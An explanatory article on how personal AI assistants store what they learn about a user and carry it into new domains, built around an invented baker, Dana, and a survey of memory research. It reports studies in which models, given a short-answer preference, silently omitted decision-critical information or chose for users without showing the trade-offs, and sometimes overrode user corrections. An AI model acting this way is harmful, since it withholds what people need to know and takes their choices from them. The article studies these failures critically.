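# How personal AI assistants carry what they learn about a user into new domains

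## What a user model is and what it means to carry it over

A personal AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for one person over many conversations. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to write replies to requests. After some months of use, the assistant usually holds a *user model*, which is everything it has stored or inferred about the person and uses to shape what it does for them. Because of the user model, people don't have to explain themselves again in every conversation. A remark about one part of someone's life can also affect an answer about another part, which sometimes helps them and sometimes doesn't.

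The idea is older than language models. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a librarian program that suggested novels based on a rough picture of the reader. Kobsa's *Generic User Modeling Systems* recounts that by the late 1990s, companies were selling central servers that let one application use what another had learned about a customer. ChatGPT gained its first memory feature in April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. But a year later, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, still found existing user models too narrow to support inferences in new contexts.

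### Five kinds of content

Dana is an invented user who runs a bakery. For a year she has asked her assistant about suppliers, prices, staff rotas and new products, and the assistant has stored five things about her. She is vegetarian and wants short answers. She prefers cheap, reversible trials to large commitments, thinks professional forecasts are worthless, and trusts her customers more than surveys.

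These five lines of text look much alike in storage, but they are different kinds of information. "Vegetarian" is a *fact* about Dana. "Wants short answers" is a *style preference*, which concerns the form of a reply, not its substance. A *taste* is a liking for one sort of thing over another, such as an aisle seat over a window seat, and Dana's list has no pure example. The line about trials is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb by which she judges or decides, even though it begins with "prefers". Her trust in customers is also a heuristic. Her view of forecasters is a *belief about the world*, which can be true or false regardless of what she likes.

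Facts about a user are easy to carry over because they stay true of the person across domains. Dana is vegetarian in Lisbon as well as at work, so the assistant only has to judge whether that matters to the question. Beliefs and heuristics also depend on things outside her. A consultant's guess at next year's pastry sales and an actuary's table of life expectancy are both professional forecasts, but a bad record in one is no evidence against the other. Her fondness for trials makes sense in a shop where testing a new loaf takes one tray of dough and sales show the result by Saturday, but few other decisions give feedback that fast.

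The stored line can also be interpreted in several ways. Dana may dismiss forecasts because one consultant cost her money, because she thinks demand in a small town is unpredictable, or because she distrusts experts in general. A year of bakery conversations could fit all three explanations, and the differences would show only when she asks about something else. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that a system keep several possible explanations of a person's behaviour and revise them as evidence arrives, instead of inferring one stable trait from one pattern.

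In *QUMem*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build a similar division into a memory system. Their example is a person who joined a swimming club (a fact), likes swimming classes with a supportive atmosphere (a preference), and tends to choose low-pressure places to exercise (a "transferable insight", close to a heuristic in the sense used here). Each applies more widely than the one before and goes further beyond what the person did.

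Their test results suggest that the last step, generalizing to new scenarios, is much harder than recalling facts the user has shared. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, an existing memory system called Mem0 scored about 73% on recall and 42% on new scenarios, while QUMem scored 80% and 59%. The gap did not appear in short histories. At 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), QUMem did slightly better on new scenarios than on recall, 74% against 69%. At a million tokens, it scored 51% on new scenarios and 88% on recall. A newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, narrowed the gap at that length to 65% against 90%. One set of tests cannot establish a rule, but these results count against the assumption that an assistant will generalize better about a person simply because it has a longer history with them.

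### How a fixed model comes to "remember"

A language model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change while Dana talks to it. Designers can build information about a user into the model itself, which the survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) classifies as internal memory. External memory is more flexible. Ordinary software keeps text about the user in a *memory store* and adds some of it to the model's input when a new request comes in.

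OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* (2026), a guide for developers, shows the whole cycle with a travel agent as its example.

1. **Extraction.** During the conversation the model can call a tool that saves a short note. Its instructions are to save only what is durable, useful for travel decisions and explicitly stated by the user.
2. **Storage.** The note first goes into a list for the current session. When the session ends, a second model merges that list into a long-term one. It removes duplicates, drops anything meant for one trip only, and keeps the newer of two conflicting notes.
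3. **Insertion.** At the start of the next session the software copies a structured profile and up to six of the most recent long-term notes into the system prompt, the block of text that the model receives ahead of the user's message. A written policy on how to use the notes goes in as well.

The model then reads the instructions, the notes and the new request as one continuous text and writes its reply. It has no other memory of the user. When Dana asks about her pension, her five lines of notes appear above the question, and unless someone has added a label, nothing in them shows that they came from conversations about bread.

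The guide's policy ranks the user's latest message first, then notes about the current trip, then long-term notes, which are treated as defaults rather than hard rules. But the policy is itself text in the prompt, so it influences the model but can't guarantee that the model will follow it. OpenAI warns developers not to treat it as a security boundary.

Other systems search the store and insert only the entries that resemble the request. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, and OpenAI's help page gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. But resemblance is only a rough guide to relevance. In an example from *HabitusMem* (2026), a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Agents given fragments of the history, such as past purchases and a negative review, order the wrong wine or none.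 *HabitusMem* proposes defining memory as the beliefs about the user that bear on the decision at hand, rather than as pieces of the record.

Information can also be lost when a note is first saved. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asks the agent to remember that they are vegetarian, and the saved note reads "Vegetarian (prefers vegetarian meal options when traveling)", which turns a general fact about the user into a preference about travel. Each note in the guide consists of a sentence, a date and a few keywords. Rich's 1979 system, Grundy, kept more than that, storing every entry with a confidence rating and the reasons for believing it.

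### Domain, transfer, reset and scope

A *domain* is an area of life or work, such as health, money or a job, with its own facts, stakes and customs. *Transfer* means using what an assistant learned about a user in one domain to serve them in another. A *reset* means starting in a new domain or session without the existing user model. A stored item's *scope* is the set of domains or situations in which the assistant may apply it, which allows a middle course between transferring everything and resetting. For example, an assistant could take Dana's diet into account in every domain but use her opinion of forecasters only in its work for the bakery.

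A user model can be carried into a new domain only because it is explicit. Kobsa observed that many commercial systems of the 1990s adjusted the screen directly in response to a customer's action, without recording the interest or goal that presumably lay behind the action. Once a system records such an assumption, it can be used for purposes other than the original one, which also means it can be misused.

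Designers have to decide where one domain ends and another begins. Researchers on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have drawn these lines in different places. *Design and Evaluation of Cross-domain Recommender Systems*, by Ferrari Dacrema, Cantador and colleagues, reports that some separate action films from comedies, some separate films from books, and some separate one service's films from another's, though in practice these levels often blur. The choice affects how an assistant would treat Dana's pension. A designer with a single category for money would group the pension with the bakery's cash flow and apply Dana's business habits to both, while a designer with a separate category for retirement would not.

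Scope can also change without anyone deciding to change it. The travel guide has two settings, this trip and all trips, which are enough for an agent that only books travel. In a general assistant, the equivalent of "all trips" is every part of Dana's life. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) ran test conversations on everyday matters such as a dinner menu or a parking form, in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models then wrote their own memory notes, which included the trait in 78% to 100% of cases. GPT-6 Luna's note generalized it, describing the user as an easily anxious person who needs gentle language.

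Unwanted carry-over is sometimes merely odd. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that the developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture also included a "Half Moon Bay" sign because he had once mentioned being there. Willison could see the sign and object to it, but carry-over is much harder to spot when it affects which facts go into an answer.

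### Dana asks about four new things

Dana now wants help with a holiday, her pension, a medical treatment and a local ballot measure. The table is a first attempt at sorting her five entries, and a reasonable person could sort some of them differently.

| Stored item | Holiday | Pension | Treatment | Ballot measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is vegetarian | Carries over | Does not | Carries over, narrowly | Does not |
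| Wants short answers | Carries over | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Prefers cheap, reversible trials | Carries over | Disputed | Disputed | Does not |
| Thinks professional forecasts are worthless | Does not | Disputed | Does not | Disputed |
| Trusts customers over surveys | Disputed | Does not | Does not | Disputed |

Her diet is relevant to choosing restaurants and slightly relevant to medicine, since some capsules contain gelatine. It isn't obviously relevant to pensions, but if she avoids meat for ethical reasons, she might not want shares in a meat company. The stored entry does not include her reasons, so it is unclear how widely even this simple fact applies.

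There is good evidence that a preference for short answers is not the safest item to apply everywhere, though it looks like it. Cahyono tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money, law and safety, and varied only what the assistant had in memory about the user. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that lacked at least one decision-critical item from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the worst case, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A short answer can still include the critical items. When asked where to set up a generator, the same Gemini model once kept the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word reply. So the assistant can give Dana short answers about the treatment, provided it works out what she must know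 before it starts cutting.

Dana's preference for trying things first suits a holiday, where she can book a refundable room or try a long weekend before committing to a fortnight. It works less well for her pension, because she can't get back the saving she misses while testing a small contribution for a year, and some choices at retirement are permanent. In medicine, a patient can often stop taking a drug but can't undo an operation, and waiting may close off options. Her rule is to pick the low-stakes, reversible option, but pensions and medicine may not offer one, and voting gives her no way to try a choice first.

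Her scorn for forecasts does the most harm in the medical case, because a prognosis is a professional forecast and a large part of what she needs to know. An assistant that played down survival or side-effect figures because of her remark about sales projections would be letting an opinion about her bakery decide a medical question. On the pension, she has more reason to distrust predictions of where the stock market will be in ten years, but not life-expectancy tables. The ballot measure may come with official cost estimates, and people can reasonably disagree about how far to trust them.

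In the bakery, customers are the people whose behaviour she is trying to predict. The nearest medical equivalent would be to trust patients' stories over clinical trials, even though the trials are stronger evidence. Her neighbours are a better source on how the ballot measure would affect her street than on what it would cost the town.

### Predicting Dana and serving her

Whether the user model predicts what Dana would choose is a different question from whether acting on that prediction would serve her. The first is fairly straightforward to test by asking the assistant what she will do and then seeing what she does. The second requires a standard of benefit, such as how things turned out or what she would endorse on reflection, and people disagree about which standard to use.

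A user model can accurately predict what someone will choose without helping the assistant serve that person well. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that Dana will pay a token sum into a pension for a year, ignore every projection and then think again. If she is 52 with no other savings, arranging this without comment would serve her badly. An assistant that had no idea what she would choose might do better by setting out the options and what each would cost her.

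*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) takes its terms for this choice from theories of political representation. A delegate follows the preferences a person has expressed, while a trustee uses judgement about what is in the person's interest. In the study, language models voted on policy questions in both roles, with the trustee version weighing short-term against long-term interests. Trustee votes weighted towards the long term came closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues, but leaned more towards the model's default positions on issues without clear agreement. Agreement with experts is only a proxy for a person's good, but the result is still evidence against using one role for everything. It supports some trustee judgement on Dana's treatment, where the medical evidence is strong, but on the ballot measure the same approach could replace her political views with the model's.

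A stored item can also push an assistant into choosing for the user, even when the item neither predicts what the user would choose nor serves the user. Twenty of the decisions in Cahyono's study depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children. Without a stored preference, the models picked an option without laying out the trade-off in 0% to 3% of answers. With the short-answers line in memory, they did so in 3% to 38%, depending on the model, and one reply just told the user to take the train. Wanting short answers doesn't indicate whether someone would rather fly. Similarly, Dana's five entries don't show what she thinks the town should spend its money on, which an assistant would need to know before it could speak for her on the ballot measure.

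## Turning a person's behaviour into a stored model

Dana's five entries are all the assistant kept from a year of conversations. Its designer could have stored those conversations in several other ways, and the choice limits what the assistant can do when Dana asks about something new.

Suppose Dana writes, "Let's bake one tray of the rye and see what Saturday brings before I pay for a second oven." An assistant could keep the message word for word, shorten it to a note that Dana likes trials, or adjust a set of numbers so that its later suggestions favour small steps. The table compares six common formats, which many systems combine.

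| Format | What it keeps | What it loses | Can the user read and correct it? | Use in other domains or by other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Every message or action, with its date | Nothing, but it contains no conclusions | Can read and delete messages, but has no conclusion to edit | Any model can read it, if a search finds the right passage |
| List of text entries | Short statements about the user | Wording, circumstances and usually reasons | Yes, line by line | Any model can read it, but entries rarely show where they apply |
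| Written summary | Main patterns, in prose | Rare details, and which evidence supports which sentence | Easy to read, but the next update may undo a correction | Any model can read it; results across domains are mixed |
| Propositions with confidence scores | Claims, their evidence and how likely they are to be true | Whatever the software could not observe | Yes, along with the evidence | Any model can read them, but confidence says nothing about scope |
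| Graph of linked facts | Facts, people, dates and the connections between them | Tone, and reasoning that does not fit a link | One fact at a time, if the software displays it | Other software must use the same structure |
| Per-user weights | Regularities in what the person does | Separate facts and reasons | No | Tied to one base model and usually one task |

### Raw history and lists of entries

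The simplest method is to keep every message and search them when a question comes in. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with six systems that turn conversations into summaries, extracted facts or linked notes. On one set of questions about long histories, the best version of plain search scored 78% and the best of the six systems scored 64%. On a second set, the gap was smaller, at 56% to 54%. Plain search also skipped the processing stage, which took five of the six systems between 6 and 88 minutes per conversation in the first set, and the sixth more than three and a half hours.

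Keeping everything helps only if the software finds the right passage. When the answering model received up to 100,000 tokens of history with no search, it scored 22% and 24%. Changing only the search model raised one plain-search method's score from 63% to 78%.

To find where the information was lost, Zhou and colleagues also bypassed the search and gave the answering model the entries that each system had built from the relevant messages. Four of the six systems still fell well short of the original messages, which suggests that they had lost the information while writing the entries. The other two had kept most of it, but ordinary search often failed to find it. Better search can fix the second problem but not the first, which is a good reason to keep the original record alongside anything built from it. The one clear advantage of the prepared memories was in recognising that the history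 didn't contain an answer, where the best of them did 7 and 15 points better.

These questions were mostly about what the conversations contained. MemoryCD, a benchmark covered in a later section, compares memory methods across domains, which is harder. Dana's remark about the rye is evidence of how she makes decisions, but it shares no words or subject with a question about her pension, so a search for similar text would probably miss it.

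A list of entries avoids some of that problem by storing the conclusion. ChatGPT's saved memories are the best-documented case. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of them from people who had exported and donated their data. About 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Only 4% followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "store" that signalled a request to save something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.6%, for 7,051 memory updates.

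Users can read, change and delete these entries, which is an advantage over most other formats. But people are unlikely to correct an entry they never asked for and don't know about. ChatGPT now also reworks its memories in the background. Some designers try to prevent bad entries instead. The extraction rules in *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, forbid saving the assistant's own speculation or treating a question as a fact, so if a user asks whether their shoe is broken, the system must not record that it is.

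### Summaries trained for use elsewhere

A written summary joins separate observations into a description of the person. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalization over repeated sessions, a model combined the previous summary with the latest conversation to write a new summary. Its instructions asked for detail, such as fond childhood memories of eating fondue instead of "likes fondue". But a detail left out of one version is missing from all later ones, unless the person mentions it again or the software goes back to the original conversations.

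In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to write such summaries. They argue that stored vectors and weights work only with the model they were trained with, while any model can use plain text and a user can inspect it. Their system, AlignXplore+, reads a history of a person's choices, usually between two options, and writes down what the person seems to prefer. They trained it in four steps, starting from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model.

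1. **Generate.** A larger model sees the early part of someone's history and the two options in a later choice, but not which one the person picked. It writes a summary of the preferences that bear on that choice.
2. **Validate.** A model uses the summary to predict the choice. The software discards the summary if the prediction is wrong.
3. **Merge.** The larger model combines the surviving summaries of one person into a single text. The software keeps it only if it leads to correct predictions for at least 80% of the choices used as a check.
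4. **Reinforce.** The small model first learns to imitate about 540,000 of these examples. It then writes its own summaries and receives a reward for useful ones.

The immediate reward for a summary *P*, written *r(P)*, is the probability that a second model gives to the option the person really chose, after reading *P*. An early summary also gets credit for the later ones built on it:

*R(P) = r(P) + γ × (average reward of the updated summaries)*

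Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later summaries count. Without this term, the model could learn to write summaries that work for the next choice but are a poor base for updates.

AlignXplore+ averaged 75.1% over nine tests, compared with 72.1% for the same small model without this training. Summarizing lowered the score on film choices, where an untrained model scored 88.6% with the raw history and 75.8% with the summary. It raised the score from 42% to 86% on a test of which style of answer people preferred. A plausible explanation is that film choices depend on particular titles, which a summary drops, while a preferred style is a pattern that must be worked out from many examples.

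The transfer tests asked whether the summaries would work in a different domain and with different models reading them.

| Test | Summaries by untrained Qwen3-8B | Summaries by AlignXplore+ |
|---|---|---|
| From dialogue preferences to news choices | 57.9% | 74.9% |
| From news choices to dialogue preferences | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Read by Qwen2.5-7B, dialogue data used in training | 60.5% | 73.9% |
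| Read by Qwen2.5-7B, new dialogue data | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| Read by GPT-OSS-20B, dialogue data used in training | 52.2% | 69.9% |
| Read by GPT-OSS-20B, new dialogue data | 73.6% | 75.7% |

In the two cross-domain tests, news choices predicted which answers people would prefer in dialogue barely better than guessing, which would score 50%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how little a news click reveals.

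The good result in the other direction has a serious limitation, because Liu and colleagues had no data on the same people in both domains. Instead, they paired dialogue users from one dataset with news readers from another, choosing the 1,000 pairs whose histories looked most alike, and used one person's history to predict the other's choices. The 74.9% therefore shows that a summary can pick up interests shared by two similar people, but not whether the way Dana chooses ovens would predict how she chooses a treatment.

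The evidence for moving summaries between models is stronger. AlignXplore+ improved on the untrained model's summaries with both readers. The gains were between 1 and 4 points on recommendation tests and much larger on the kind of dialogue data it was trained on. Someone who changes assistants could probably take a written summary with them, even if the new assistant still couldn't identify which parts apply in which domain.

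### General User Models, step by step

The General User Model (GUM) from Shaikh and colleagues learns from what a person does on a computer instead of what they tell an assistant. It stores what it learns as *propositions*, one-sentence statements about the user, each with a confidence score.

1. **Observe.** Software takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a model that can read images describes what is on the screen and what the user is doing. GUM can also take in emails, notifications and files.
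2. **Audit.** Before saving anything, GUM looks up what the user normally shares and with whom. A model then judges whether the user would expect the new information to be recorded. It should block a bank password, for example.
3. **Propose.** A language model explains what the observation suggests and writes a proposition, such as "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing."
4. **Score.** The model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and estimates how quickly the statement will go out of date.
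5. **Retrieve.** Software finds older propositions that share words with the new one. It favours recent ones and avoids near-duplicates, and a model then labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated.
6. **Revise.** The model reads the old and new propositions with their evidence, then rewrites the statement and its scores.

The preference for recent material comes from multiplying each proposition's relevance, *r*, by *e^(−2αt)*, where *t* is the proposition's age in days and *α* is its decay rate. At a decay rate of 0.1, a week-old proposition keeps about a quarter of its relevance. Applications can switch this adjustment off, which would make sense for lasting traits.

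Revision can also remove the circumstances in which a proposition was true. In the paper's example, two propositions each have a confidence of 6: that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and that the user sent some to a colleague during a meeting. Revision turns these into the broader claim that the user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, with a confidence of 10. A confidence score measures how likely a statement is to be true of someone, so it can't replace a record of where the statement applies.

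GUM makes correction fairly easy. Each proposition comes with the observations and reasoning behind it, and users can edit, delete or add propositions. If revision reduces a proposition's confidence to zero, GUM keeps the proposition visible to the user but leaves it out of normal searches. Any application with permission can query GUM in ordinary language for relevant propositions.

Shaikh and colleagues first tested GUM on email. Eighteen people, most of them from an academic institution, each gave it their last 200 messages and judged 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. They rated 76% of the full system's propositions as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The reduced versions scored about as well, at 73% and 74%, but participants preferred the full system's propositions in direct comparisons.

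The confidence scores were evaluated using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. Zero is perfect, and giving every statement a 50% chance scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, much better than the 0.36 of a version that revised propositions without retrieving older ones. But giving every statement the same 76% chance would have scored about 0.18, so the individual confidence scores added little beyond the average.

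In the second study, five people ran Gumbo, an assistant built on GUM, on their own computers for five days. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did. They rated 79% of the sampled propositions as accurate, but GUM's confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every proposition 50% confidence. The errors came mainly from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence. Participants gave 25% of Gumbo's suggestions one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. One participant was impressed that Gumbo had learned their habit of starting a bare outline for each new research idea and had drafted one for a framework they were reading about.

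That is a useful example of carrying a habit to a new topic, though still within the same person's research. Neither study tested whether propositions from one domain improved help in another. Several email participants pointed out that their inbox didn't represent their life well, and some models put too much weight on a hobby or a recent purchase.

### Linked facts

A graph stores facts as connections between people, things and events. *Scalaris* (2026), a memory design for workplace assistants, records when each connection is true, so an assistant could tell Dana's current flour supplier from a former one. *Scalaris* also keeps the original messages. *HyperMem* (2026) groups conversations into topics and episodes and links every fact to the episode it came from.

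Graphs suit questions about who, when and what is connected to what. Rules of judgement are harder to represent, because a link can easily show that Dana prefers trials but can't easily show the circumstances that make a trial sensible. The extra structure also doesn't guarantee better answers. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, HyperMem scored 62% and 40% on the two sets of questions, below the best plain search on both.

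### Weights and reward models

A designer can also store a person's behaviour in the model itself. The usual method is an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained on one person's history and added to an unchanged base model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters for 19 people to predict how each of them would tag films. An adapter for a model with 1.7 billion weights had about 17 million weights and took up 35 megabytes.

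The old adapters did not fit newer versions of the base model, which had different layers and a different vocabulary. Starting over with the manufacturer's general adapter lowered accuracy by 15 points on one upgrade and 12 on another. Chen and colleagues instead ran the old personal model on stored film descriptions, recorded its predictions and trained a new adapter to match them. This preserved the earlier accuracy, and in one test on a phone it took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery. However, the method also copies the old model's mistakes.

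The user also can't do much about such mistakes. If Dana's distrust of forecasters were spread over 17 million numbers, she would have no line to read or delete. Deleting her history wouldn't remove the distrust either, because the adapter would keep what it learned from that history. Storing separate weights for each user also takes up space. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) estimates 18 to 22 gigabytes for 1,024 users under two existing methods, compared with 151 megabytes for a design in which users share most of the weights.

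A *reward model* scores possible answers so an assistant can learn to write the better ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes versions that split the score into a part for the individual and a part for qualities that everyone wants. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained one shared model with no separate weights for each user. It reads one to three samples of a person's writing, compares two new texts with them, explains its reasoning and gives each text a score.

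The model was trained on about 17,200 pairs of texts based on the writing of 63 authors. In each pair, one text matched the author's style and the other came from a different author or a language model. Training began with worked examples, then used a reward of +1 when the model scored the matching text higher, 0 when it didn't, and −1 when its answer was in the wrong format. With authors it had not seen before, the larger version chose correctly in 93.8% of cases on news articles and 94.6% on a mixed collection. It reached 92.3% on blogs, interviews and chat logs, which were absent from training, though that test had only three authors and 439 pairs.

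These figures are far higher than the 51.1% for news choices and dialogue, but the tasks are very different. PersRM-R1 recognises how someone writes, and people probably keep more of their style from an email to a blog than they keep of their judgement from business to medicine. A much larger general model, Llama 3.1 70B, also scored 93.7% on the unfamiliar kinds of writing without this training, so the method mainly made a small model as good as a large one. Users can see and replace the writing samples, but there is no stored belief for them to correct. Li and colleagues expect the approach to work outside writing style but did not test it there.

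### How to write down a heuristic

One advantage of storing rules of judgement as text is that someone can later add a limit to a rule. This works best if each entry has five parts. The *condition* is when the rule applies, and the *action* is what the assistant should do. The *reason* is why the rule works. The *exceptions* are cases where the rule fails even though the condition seems to hold. The *provenance* is when and in which domain the rule came up, and whether the user said it or the assistant inferred it.

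Some evidence suggests that this kind of structure helps. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) tested whether an agent would apply corrections about work for one company to work for another. The agent complied 55% of the time with raw excerpts of past sessions in its prompt, 63% with annotated excerpts and 70% with a graph. A version that also learned from the agent's own failed steps reached 82%. The final version turned corrections into short instructions, each with a trigger that determined when the agent would see it, and reached 95% with about a tenth of the text. Each version added several features at once, so the gains can't be attributed to the format alone, and the researchers built the test themselves.

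One of the 71 scenarios tested for harm from applying a lesson in the wrong place. The agent passed every time with no memory, failed every time with annotated excerpts or the graph, and passed again with triggered instructions.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor's results also give a reason not to store justifications. When they added a one-sentence justification to each rule, compliance stayed level or fell slightly, because the model sometimes used the justification to override the rule. That is a fault when the user has corrected the same task before, but it may be right to override Dana's bakery rule when she moves from bread to medicine. A sensible compromise would be to use the justification when deciding whether a rule applies, and leave it out of the prompt if the rule does apply. This still needs testing.

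*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for exceptions, using teams of agents working on programming, planning and factual questions. Each stored rule came with conditions for using it, conditions for avoiding it and a record of earlier corrections. When a rule did harm, the system checked whether the rule was wrong or an agent had used a sound rule in the wrong situation. It rewrote wrong rules, but could add an exception to a misapplied one without changing its wording. Scores fell by 1.8 points on planning and 1.2 on programming without the features that matched rules to their conditions and showed those conditions to the agents. These effects are modest, and the method depends on repeating a task with and without the rule, which nobody can do with Dana's operation.

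Recording where an entry came from helps an assistant judge how far to trust it. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) uses a template that records who made a statement, whether it was certain or speculative, and which turns of the conversation it came from. The template has no field for the domain, although a designer could work that out from the original turns. Shaikh and colleagues found that GUM took a phishing email as evidence of a participant's own interests and gave the resulting proposition fairly high confidence. An entry labelled "inferred from an unsolicited email" would have been easier to doubt. A link to the source is useful only while the source exists, so an assistant that deletes old conversations for privacy should at least keep the date, the domain and a short quotation.

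### Dana's rule, as a slogan and in full

In Dana's memory store, the rule is a single line: "Prefers cheap, reversible trials to large commitments." A full entry could look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Dana can test an option at little cost, return to where she started, and learn something useful within days or weeks |
| Action | Suggest the smallest test that would settle the question, and a date for checking the result |
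| Reason | A failed loaf costs one tray of dough, and Saturday's sales show whether people want it (Dana said this) |
| Exceptions | Delay could cause lasting harm, or the test would not show the outcome that matters (added by the assistant, not yet confirmed by Dana) |
| Provenance | Dana said it about new loaves in March and June; the assistant also inferred it when she put off buying an oven in September. All the evidence is from the bakery |

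The notes in brackets matter because a model asked to fill in five fields will usually put something in each. A guessed reason that looks like Dana's own could mislead the assistant more than an empty field would.

Now suppose a doctor has found a growth and advises Dana to have it removed within the month because it is likely to spread. She asks the assistant whether she should have the operation or wait. If the assistant has only the slogan, the operation looks like the large commitment and three months of waiting looks like the small trial. It might recommend waiting and add that this fits how she likes to make decisions. But waiting is not reversible here, because if the growth spreads, Dana can't go back and choose the earlier operation. The slogan gives the assistant no reason to check for that.

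The full entry gives the assistant several chances to notice that the rule doesn't fit. The condition fails because Dana could not return to where she started, and the first exception applies because delay could cause lasting harm. The provenance also shows that she has never applied the rule to her health. The assistant should therefore leave the rule out, explain the risks of operating and of waiting, and help her prepare questions for the doctor. It could still suggest a second opinion if she can get one before the operation. None of this is guaranteed, since the model must correctly judge that waiting is dangerous.

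The rule is useful for some medical questions, which a simpler ban on all medical uses would exclude. If a pharmacist tells Dana that two hay fever tablets are equally suitable and that she can safely stop taking either, trying one for a week meets every part of the condition. Since all the evidence comes from the bakery, the assistant should suggest this rather than assume she wants it.

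## Estimating how much of a person's judgement holds in a new domain

All the evidence for Dana's rule about cheap trials comes from the bakery. Before an assistant uses the rule in a new domain, it needs to estimate how likely Dana is to judge the same way there, and how well that way of judging would work. Psychologists have studied how consistent people are across domains in their attitudes to risk and their political beliefs. Their results limit what transfer can achieve, because an assistant can't carry over a pattern that the person doesn't have.

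Most of the results are correlations. A correlation of 0 between two measures means that a person's score on one doesn't help predict their score on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly.

### Attitudes to risk

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked 560 students how likely they were to do 101 risky things involving money, health and safety, recreation, ethics or social life. The list included co-signing a friend's car loan, bungee jumping and driving home after three drinks. Students who took more financial risks also tended to take more health risks, with a correlation of 0.46.

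In a later study of 357 students, Weber and colleagues reworded some questions and separated gambling from investing. The correlation between financial and health risks was now 0.29, and nearly all of it came from gambling. Gambling correlated 0.44 with health risks, while investing correlated only 0.04. Random variation in people's answers, which can lower correlations, doesn't explain this gap. Correcting for the reliability of the two scales raises the 0.29 to about 0.36 and the 0.04 only to 0.05.

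Weber and colleagues also classified 116 students as risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking in each of five domains. Nobody was risk-averse in all five and only four were risk-seeking in all five, which the researchers took as evidence that risk-taking depends on the domain. But only about one student in seven was classified as risk-averse in any given domain, so few could have been risk-averse in all five. Students' attitudes often weakened from one domain to the next but rarely reversed. Only two students were risk-averse in one domain and risk-seeking in another, compared with about 30 if the domains had been unrelated.

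To find out why risk-taking varied, Weber and colleagues fitted a simple equation to each student's answers in each domain:

*Likelihood of doing it = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c*

Here *b* is the person's attitude to the risk they perceive, and a negative value means they avoid it. Of the 116 students, 99 avoided perceived risk in at least one domain and sought it in none. Students who did dangerous things mostly thought them fairly safe or expected to gain a lot from them. However, the size of *b* in one domain did not predict its size in another. An assistant can therefore assume that Dana dislikes risk, as most people do, but it still has to find out whether she sees the operation or waiting as the risky choice.

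A larger study found more evidence of a general trait. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, reports of habits such as smoking, and tasks played for money. Their model explained only 31% of the variation, and one general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. The factor was stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between two sessions six months apart. Dana probably has a lasting general attitude to risk, but it plays only a small part in any particular choice.

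The general factor hardly showed up in the money tasks, which had an average correlation of 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with the questionnaires. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap across 358 measures and 579,114 people. Questions about willingness to take risks had an average correlation of 0.41 with one another, but correlations between different types of measure were around 0.1 or lower. If Dana calls herself cautious, that is better evidence of how she would describe herself in another domain than of what she would do there.

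Even the figures for health may not apply to her operation. *DOSPERT+M*, a later extension of the scale, points out that the original health questions cover preventive behaviour, not medical care. Someone's record on seat belts and binge drinking may be a poor guide to how they feel about surgery.

### Political beliefs

Political opinions are also less connected than they may seem. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used the word *constraint* for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. He compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the public, using a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1, like a correlation.

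| Average association | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Both groups were less predictable across the two domains than within either one. The candidates were slightly more predictable across domains than the public was within a domain.

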